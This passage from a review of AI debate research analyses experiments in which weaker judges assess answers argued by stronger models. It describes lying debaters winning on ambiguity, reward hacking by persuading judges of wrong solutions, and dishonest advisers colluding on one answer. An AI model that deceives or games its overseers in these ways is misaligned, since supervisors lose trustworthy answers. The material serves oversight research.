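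The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic, where the wrong answer was a proof with some statements negated. In 11 of these the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. That bears directly on the refutation claim, because the honest debater had refuted the lie and still lost. The other twelve came from the set about popular falsehoods. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the liar won by choosing a convenient reading, much as liars had in OpenAI's physics debates.

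More persuasive debaters helped less than they had in the study by Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters on their opening arguments, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge. When the text was hidden from the judge, the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. When no text was hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and accuracy showed little trend. All five argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Because the judge was at least as capable as every debater, these debates are a poor model of a weak judge hearing strong debaters.

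Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran similar debates on the questions about popular falsehoods. More capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters were not more successful. This is reassuring for anyone worried that more capable debaters will persuade judges of false answers, but it does not support the prediction that better debaters make judges more accurate.

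### When the adviser picks the answer

An adviser that is free to choose will usually defend the answer it believes. To study this case, Kenton and colleagues selected the consultancies in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have given itself (open consultancy). They selected debates in the same way, with one debater defending its own choice and the other having to oppose it.

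In open consultancy, judges sided with the adviser about equally often whether the adviser's choice was right or wrong. Rewarding a model on such verdicts would reinforce its mistakes about as often as its correct answers. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and for the weaker judges it was worse.

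The reason is that the adviser model chose the right answer 84% of the time on the five sets without a hidden text, so a judge who always agrees is right equally often. If a debate lets the judge catch half of the wrong choices, accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but also rejecting 9.5% of the right choices cancels that gain (0.095 × 84 ≈ 8). Kenton and colleagues argued that catching wrong answers matters most in training. If they are right, debate may be worth a small loss of accuracy. How large a loss designers should accept depends on how a model responds to having right answers rejected, which this experiment did not measure.

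### A critic instead of a rival

William Saunders and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and Nat McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), studied critics, models that assess a proposed answer instead of defending a rival one. As Elasky and colleagues summarize this work, written critiques helped people find flaws in model-written summaries and code, although critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticize, so critics may get no better at catching mistakes if the models writing the answers improve equally.

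In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 version of debate, one copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy, the critic, decided whether it was correct and gave reasons. Both copies then made speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and produce a new grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution. A program checked the judge's verdicts against tests for the programming problems and against the correct grid for the puzzles.

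In one programming problem, a critic helped a judge spot a faulty program. The task is to build a tree of *n* points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when all the other points hang directly from the root. With three points, the total is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so a request for 3 is impossible, but the program would accept it. The judge who heard this objection worked through the three-point case and rejected the program, while a judge who had not heard it traced the supplied examples and approved the program.

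The same forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), also describes a failure. A program gave wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero that the code did not have, and it confidently dismissed the objection. A critic may also suspect that an answer is wrong but be unable to say where, which leaves the judge with nothing specific to check.

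### How much the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right and a judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38, the average of an F1 score of about 0.76 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones. The choice of score matters because judges tend to agree with a lone adviser.

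In the first set of results, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) for three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no detectable difference for the other two. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of the eight pairings. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight. "Answer alone" means the judge saw the solution without any speeches, and "first critique" means the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech.

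| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | First critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
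| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. On mathematics, gpt-oss counts as a success because debate beat consultancy by six points, but the judge did just as well with the answer alone. The gap arose because consultancy made the judge worse and debate did not. Compared with the answer alone, full debate helped in four cases, by about 5 to 19 points, all involving the three pairings that gained in the first set of results.

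Debate's gain over consultancy on code also depended on the judge's prompt, which originally included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and the debate score hardly changed, which halved the gain to 7.3 points. They did not repeat this check on the logic puzzles, so those gains may be too high for the same reason.

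A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards judges for a more even mix of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 11 points on both sets of logic puzzles and 8 on code for the larger Qwen pairing. On mathematics it was 2.5 points for that pairing and 5 for gpt-oss. Debate also scored higher in all five successful cases on a second measure, which gives zero to any judge who guesses. The gains are therefore real, but most are smaller in plain accuracy than in macro-F1.

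In pilot debates on mathematics, models had often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published within the previous few months. This was a problem because a critic who exposes a bad step in such a solution refutes the argument without showing that the answer is wrong.

The same commenter's more basic objection was that this was "just a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposer, and no model had to defend something it believed to be false. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debate under training. The experiment shows that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but it doesn't test whether lies are harder to tell than to refute.

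### A prediction or a narrower claim?

Elasky and colleagues explained why three of the first five pairings succeeded and two did not by arguing that debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks what the critic says instead of summarizing it. In the three successful pairings, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when it saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equal at this, even though the debaters were better than the judges at solving the problems. The judges in those two pairings also checked less when a critic was present. The share of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts that showed evidence of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

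Elasky and colleagues found this condition by looking at the results it explains. They had also considered two other measures, the judge's ability to solve the problems and how much better each debater was at checking solutions than at writing them. Neither matched the split. With five pairings, a measure that has nothing to do with debate has a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures, because there are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five. If researchers try three unrelated measures, the chance that at least one fits is

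1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

They called the condition a well-supported hypothesis within their own experiments and warned that it might reflect broader differences between the models.

A second experiment was a harder test of the first part of the condition. Elasky and colleagues gave the same code debates to a judge as large as the debaters, which removed much of the critic's advantage. The judge's score with the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score with a full debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3. The condition implies this fall, but the gain could have held up if the better judge had also made better use of the debate.

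But the fall may only show that judges adopt the critic's opinion. Any judge who does this will get the critic's own score, so the gain will be the critic's score minus the judge's unaided score. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score with the critic was within three points of the critic's own. A judge who adopted good objections and rejected bad ones should have beaten the critic.

Elasky and colleagues came closer to this explanation in their June update, where they wrote that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. Their figures, however, suggest that the judge deferred only some of the time. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always agreed with the critic would have scored 1 and 0. The judge rejected nearly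 half of the critic's mistakes, although the critic probably made these mistakes on harder problems.

This also puts the second part of the condition in doubt. A judge who believes a better critic without checking will improve as long as the critic is honest, so checking may not be necessary. Both parts held in the three successes and both failed in the two failures, so the first five pairings can't establish whether both are needed. Experimenters could show judges only the critic's verdict, without the reasons. If the judges do as well as before, the reasons didn't help them. Experimenters could also add false objections and see which judges reject them.

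The condition is partly justified, because the proposal always assumed that debaters would be more capable than the judge. Irving and Askell had also suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. Elasky and colleagues added a way to measure the critic's advantage and found that being better than the judge at solving problems is not enough. They recommend that designers compare critic and judge on a small labelled sample before using debate, although the questions debate is meant for have no such labels.

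Elasky and colleagues could have used the three mathematics pairings to turn the condition into a novel prediction, by measuring the critic's advantage for each pairing and publishing a forecast before running the debates. Instead, the June update describes a threshold of judge ability that varies by subject, which is hard to refute because the threshold can move after each result. The claim that "debate helps when the critic beats the judge" was narrowed after the fact, though the experiment with a stronger judge gives it some support. Elasky and colleagues planned to pair critics and judges from different model families. All eight pairings so far put related models together, so the new pairings would be a good opportunity to publish a forecast first.

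### Advisers who can change their minds

If judges mostly adopt the advisers' opinion, designers might do better to improve that opinion. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, with two advisers who disagree but both aim to find the right answer. In each turn, the advisers look for the premise or step they disagree on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge decides once they agree or after five turns.

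Jiang and colleagues took questions from three collections of very hard multiple-choice questions and kept only the 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. They compared their method with debate, in which neither model could switch answers, and with two advisers who each argued for five turns without seeing the other's arguments.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
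|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the more accurate adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate's large advantage over a judge working alone is misleading, because the judge alone had to choose among all the options, whereas the debate narrowed them to two, one of which was certain to be right. Choosing between those two at random would be right 50% of the time, slightly more often than judges were after a debate. Collaborative resolution did better than random choice, but not quite as well as always trusting the stronger model in each pair.

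Collaboration also leaves little for a judge to do. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. If both advisers settle on the same mistake, nobody is likely to catch it. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and they assume that advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that dishonest models would defeat both debate and collaboration. But debate gives each model a reason to expose the other's lie, while two dishonest advisers who want the same outcome can agree on one. Their method competes with debate as a way to get good answers from cooperative models, but it lacks the incentive to expose lies that the 2018 proposal relied on to guard against deceptive ones.

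With the first pair of advisers, collaboration's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges, at 6.3 points on average, and debate did slightly better with stronger judges. This fits Irving and Askell's threshold, though the differences are small. Jiang and colleagues also proved that collaboration beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the advisers' confidence is reasonably accurate. This result is unsurprising, because the proof assumes that such a judge can only guess between two disputed answers.

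### Rounds that change nothing

Michael and colleagues did not compare debate with a setup in which two advisers never answer each other. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, judges did better without rebuttals in eight of twelve comparisons, and by about eight points on average. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. In the three successful pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan and colleagues had found much the same in debates about texts hidden from the judge.

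These results fit poorly with a theory in which each further exchange lets a judge decide harder questions. Elasky and colleagues noted that current debaters may not know how to use later rounds, which might become useful once models are trained to win debates. But in their experiment, the later speeches had little to correct. A rebuttal exposes a false objection, and their critics seldom invented objections. Most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, which the proposer had no reason to dispute. A critic rewarded for winning might invent more problems, and then the proposer's replies could matter.

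That explanation doesn't cover the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, where one side always had to defend a wrong answer. At least in logic, the obstacle there seems to have been the judge's reasoning. A judge who fails to recognize a correct refutation in the first round may not be helped by hearing it again.

The tasks may also have been too shallow for a rebuttal to help. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. This is the two-statement case of the 2018 theorem, ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where *x* is a solution and *y* is an objection, and the theory predicts no benefit from a third statement. On such tasks, neither useless rebuttals nor successful critiques are evidence about the theorem's account of long debates.

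The format of the debates could also matter. Debaters in these experiments mostly wrote free text, without the explicit claims and single disputed objection that OpenAI introduced in 2020 to stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the free-form format directly.

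A fair test of whether more rounds help needs questions that one exchange can't settle, such as counting primes. If the range is 1 to 1,024 and the judge can check only one number, the debaters need ten exchanges to reach it, halving the range each time. Accuracy should stay low in shorter debates and rise sharply at around the tenth round, and doubling the range should delay that rise by one round. If accuracy doesn't rise even when the transcripts show both debaters splitting the range correctly, the problem is the judge's ability to follow a debate, and more rounds won't fix it.

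## Judges who start out with a mistaken belief

A judge who can follow a refutation may still reject it because it contradicts something they already believe. Irving and colleagues worried about this belief bias in 2018, but they also hoped that debate might reduce bias. Debates about hidden stories can't show whether it does, since nobody has firm opinions about a story they have never read. Two research groups have since run debates on questions that the judges had answered beforehand, often wrongly.

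### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views. Between them, the judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Then they either heard a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single GPT-4o adviser that defended the right answer half the time. The debaters and advisers could cite reference sources. Afterwards, the judges answered again.

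| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that judges did better after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points among those with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics (the second difference is not significant, p = 0.2). Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate, so the larger difference among mainstream judges doesn't show that debate mainly helps people who are already well informed. It arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When a lying adviser contradicted a judge who had been right, mainstream judges gave up the right answer 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time.

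In 2019, Irving and Askell suspected that debate might improve one group of judges and make another more prejudiced. There is no sign of that here, since both groups gained equally. However, the sceptics were almost as accurate as the others to begin with, so their general views seldom misled them on these claims. For example, someone who distrusts official advice about masks could easily agree with the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks.

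Judges were also overconfident after both methods. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

In the final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues added human judges on climate change. Debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. The overall lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was probably about 4.

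### Ten subjects that few people know well

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, connected the general belief more closely to the question. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people have not heard of, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. One pair was about whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then wrote pairs of specific statements, so that a person who believed the false general statement would tend to believe the false specific one too. In the aircraft example, one specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable.

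The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the debate about aircraft, one pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist in working form. The study had 507 participants, and each saw only one debate or consultancy.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
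| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The improvement after debate is significant (p = .028, adjusted for the number of tests). The comparison with consultancy is less clear, because the two groups started ten points apart and their final accuracies differ by about nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight. The improvement after debate doesn't seem to come from judges just guessing again, which can raise the accuracy of a group that starts below 50% on a question with two answers, as this one did. Guessing again would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, but 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one.

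The judges with a false general belief are the most relevant to the 2018 worry. Thirteen of them switched to the right answer and two to the wrong one. That split would be unlikely by chance if this were the only test (p ≈ .007), but it is not significant after adjusting for the other tests (p = .163). Even after the debate, more than half of this group chose the wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges who change their minds about one claim do better on related ones. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, the question might be whether the aircraft in an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0). Carro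 and colleagues thought the benefit probably carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% accuracy of judges who answered the debated question. With so few judges, though, accuracy on the related question could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than on the debated one.

### What the opponent contributes

The percentages in the two papers are detailed enough to work out how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

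| Condition | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Ten subjects, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Ten subjects, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, judges corrected their mistakes about as often after consultancy as after debate. Debate did better overall because far fewer judges abandoned a right answer. On COVID-19, a third of the judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer changed their minds after a debate, compared with 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

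This is partly because a judge with a mistaken belief hears somebody defend it in every debate. In consultancy, half of the advisers were honest. When an honest adviser contradicted a judge who was wrong about COVID-19, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time, so most of these judges did not hold their beliefs very firmly.

The debate rows are also relevant to the refutation claim. Wrong answers were about three times as easy to dislodge as right ones. If the honest debater had no advantage over the liar, the two should have been about equally easy to dislodge. But some judges may have held on to right answers because they already knew them, which would produce the same pattern without any help from the debate.

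### Giving a belief to a language model

Both groups repeated their experiments with model judges and told some of them to hold particular beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and pandemic views of their human judges. After debates in which the debaters knew the persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a persona. But the personas did not make it judge more like the people it was imitating. After debates, it agreed with them 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. The higher accuracy is therefore little evidence about how prejudiced people respond to debate.

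Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate depended on the model, as it had for model judges of code and logic. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068). Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers from training, so there was little for debate to correct.

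Carro and colleagues told models to hold a false belief and answer from that point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. After debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that stayed wrong may have given more weight to the instruction to answer from the assigned point of view. The contrast in the paper's title between people and weaker models is therefore only partly about beliefs, because a person with a mistaken belief has no instruction to keep it.

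### Several judges

Irving and colleagues suggested correcting for human error by taking a majority vote among several judges. Carro and colleagues tried this by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements are significant (p = .028), and 65.3% is the highest accuracy human judges reached in the study.

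Much of this improvement follows from the arithmetic of voting. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

When each judge has a *p* = 45% chance of being right, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, and at *p* = 58% it is right 61.9% of the time. A 13-point rise for individuals therefore becomes a 19-point rise for majorities. The results here match this almost exactly, with individual judges in these groups improving by 13 points and majority votes by 19.4. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have, so it helps once the average judge is right more often than not, but hurts if most judges share a mistake. In the 36 groups where most members held the false general belief, the majority was still wrong 58% of the time after the debate.

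Weighting by confidence changed the outcome in favour of the right answer in only two more groups than a plain majority did. It also differs from the 2018 suggestion of giving more weight to people who judge well, which requires a record of their past verdicts.

Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2% correct. Panels of model judges did worse if they had to agree, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%, as members in the minority gave in. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority members abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%), but in panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned wrong answers more often (27.8% against 11.1%). Carro and colleagues thought the Sonnet 4 result could challenge the claim that lies are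 harder to tell than to refute. But a panel member who is outnumbered four to three is under a kind of pressure that a judge in an ordinary debate is not, so the result is better evidence about how to choose a panel.

### Believing the AI

A judge's mistaken belief may also come from the AI being supervised. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

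The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by agreeing with every answer and doing no research. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants in both groups became more confident in its answer after checking it. Several explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support. Experts thought that only 39% of the points on the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

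This experiment was not a debate, and nobody had the job of finding the contradicting evidence. In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had tried a limited form of debate in which 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. This earlier experiment had no rebuttals, so it provides little evidence about the 2018 game.

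The experiments on debate leave a gap, because their judges usually don't know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. In practice, a supervisor will often know or guess that answer, and may trust it for good reasons. Experimenters could tell judges which debater is defending the model's own answer, and measure how often the opponent still wins when that answer is wrong.

### From facts to moral questions

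Neither study found that human judges clung to their mistaken beliefs, or that liars exploited those beliefs well enough to lower accuracy. Either finding would have counted against the hope about bias that Irving and colleagues had stated seven years earlier. But neither group ran the comparison that the 2018 paper proposed, between debates of one step and debates of two or three. All of their debates had three rounds, so the replies may have added nothing to the opening arguments.

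A simpler possible explanation for the improvement is that people learn from reading relevant facts in any form. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2024) in which debates between several AI personas changed people's beliefs no more than an ordinary presentation of search results did, although the debates helped people with a strong tendency towards bias. To rule out this explanation, the COVID-19 study would have needed a group of judges who read the cited sources without any debate.

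The two studies also leave out the hardest case, in which judges hold a strong belief that bears directly on the claim. Rahman and colleagues chose people with strong beliefs but asked about claims on which those beliefs often made little difference. Carro and colleagues asked about claims that followed from the belief, but deliberately chose topics on which beliefs are weak. They explained that topics on which people hold strong beliefs, such as politics, often have no agreed right answer, so an experimenter can't tell whether a judge who changed sides was corrected or merely persuaded.

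Irving and colleagues feared that a judge might start from a mistaken sentiment on moral questions, which measurements alone may not settle. A measurement can end a debate about whether masks block particles. But if the debate is about whether a government may require people to wear them, the two debaters could agree on every measurement and still face a judge who cares more about liberty than either of them expected. Success on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that debate would work on moral ones, though failure on factual questions would have been a bad sign for both.

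Experimenters can measure some moral mistakes without knowing the right answer. In Irving's example of a group assessing a job applicant, they could give judges the same application under two different names. A judge whose verdict depends on the name is biased, and the experimenters could see whether that dependence shrinks as debates get longer. But this test detects only inconsistency, so a judge who believes that nobody over fifty deserves an interview would pass it by rejecting all such applicants, whatever their names.

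## Training language models to win debates

Most experiments so far have measured whether a debate helps a judge assess existing answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, after which a user would take the model's answer without running a debate. The training therefore succeeds if the model's own answers become more truthful. A judge who is usually right does not guarantee this, because a model trained on the judge's verdicts also learns from the mistaken ones.

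### When a verdict becomes a reward

In a made-up example, a model solves 60% of its problems, and the judge accepts 95% of its right solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. The judge is right 89% of the time, and the model earns a reward for 65% of its solutions. If the model learns more mathematics and solves 70% of the problems, its reward rises to 72.5%. If it instead learns to write so convincingly that the judge accepts 60% of its wrong solutions, its reward rises to 81% and the judge's accuracy falls to 73%. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so the model may become more convincing without solving more problems. This is reward hacking, which means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

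Debate is supposed to prevent this by training an opponent at the same time. The opponent is rewarded for exposing wrong solutions, so it has an incentive to point out each new trick. But it learns from the same fallible judge and can pick up tricks of its own.

Elasky and colleagues assessed whether their judges' verdicts could serve as rewards for training. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower in debate than in consultancy, and the share of right solutions they rejected was about the same. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But nobody trained a model on these verdicts, so the wrong solutions came from models that had not had a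 chance to learn what the judges overlook.

### Debaters with assigned answers

In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters. He trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote a single argument without reading the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. The more strongly the judge preferred one answer, the more its defender gained and the other debater lost.

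Radhakrishnan trained both the debaters and the judge, showing the judge the right answers to the 1,586 training questions. Over 50 training steps, the debaters became more persuasive and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. These figures compare the judge before and after its own training, averaged over the same range of debaters, so they show that the judge improved but not whether training the debaters helped. A second judge, trained on the same questions without reading any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about assessing arguments.

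Radhakrishnan plotted the judge's accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong trend. He thought this was probably because the models were not yet capable enough. Accuracy also depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, though less so when the judge was trained. Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that training the judge and debaters together would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it uses knowledge of the truth that debate is supposed to work without.

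Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael instead trained only the debaters and kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al. Without that training, it sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy easy for debate to beat.

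The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4. Then it wrote two versions of each speech, played the debate out from both, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. A debate had two turns, so this produced one pair of speeches in the first turn and two in the second. With two sides to each of 1,252 questions, that makes

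1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs

in each of two rounds of training.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the version trained only by imitation. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained debater argued than when two copies of the imitation-only version did (p < 10⁻⁶). Training an adviser to persuade the same judge without an opponent raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 36% to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate.

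Arnesen and colleagues added two comparisons that show where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, defending a right or a wrong answer | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Debaters answering each other can account for at most the other two points, and some of that may be due to the debaters' different training. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet seem to play a role in the judge's decisions.

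By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The adviser quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Its verdicts on debaters from different stages of training had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for advisers. An adviser that has learned good arguments should persuade both judges, so this one had probably learned what worked on the judge used in training. Having an opponent seems to have kept the debater from doing the same.

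This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide that judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. The debaters became skilled by training to win, the judge never learned from their speeches, and Radhakrishnan's experiment shows that the result could have been different. But the gain is small, and a debater that quotes twice as much of a hidden story may help mainly by supplying evidence.

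Neither experiment could show whether training makes a model honest. Both assigned each debater an answer to defend, so half of the training rewarded a model for defending a wrong answer, and nobody asked the trained models which answer was correct. Irving and colleagues preferred to let debaters choose their answers, partly because designers would then avoid "explicitly training agents for deception".

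### Selecting drafts in place of training

In more recent experiments, one model proposes a solution and a critic responds, so researchers can measure whether the solutions improve. But training runs are expensive, and their results depend on many technical settings. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting from a large pool of drafts, a technique Khan and colleagues had used on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model scored every combination.

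A proposer that draws *n* solutions from this pool and keeps the one the judge likes best behaves somewhat like a proposer that has trained for longer. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance that the proposer keeps it is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the proposer ends up with the most convincing solution about 18% of the time, compared with 2% if it draws only one. The critic can select its most damaging critique in the same way. The researchers could therefore strengthen either side without changing the other, which is hard to do in real training.

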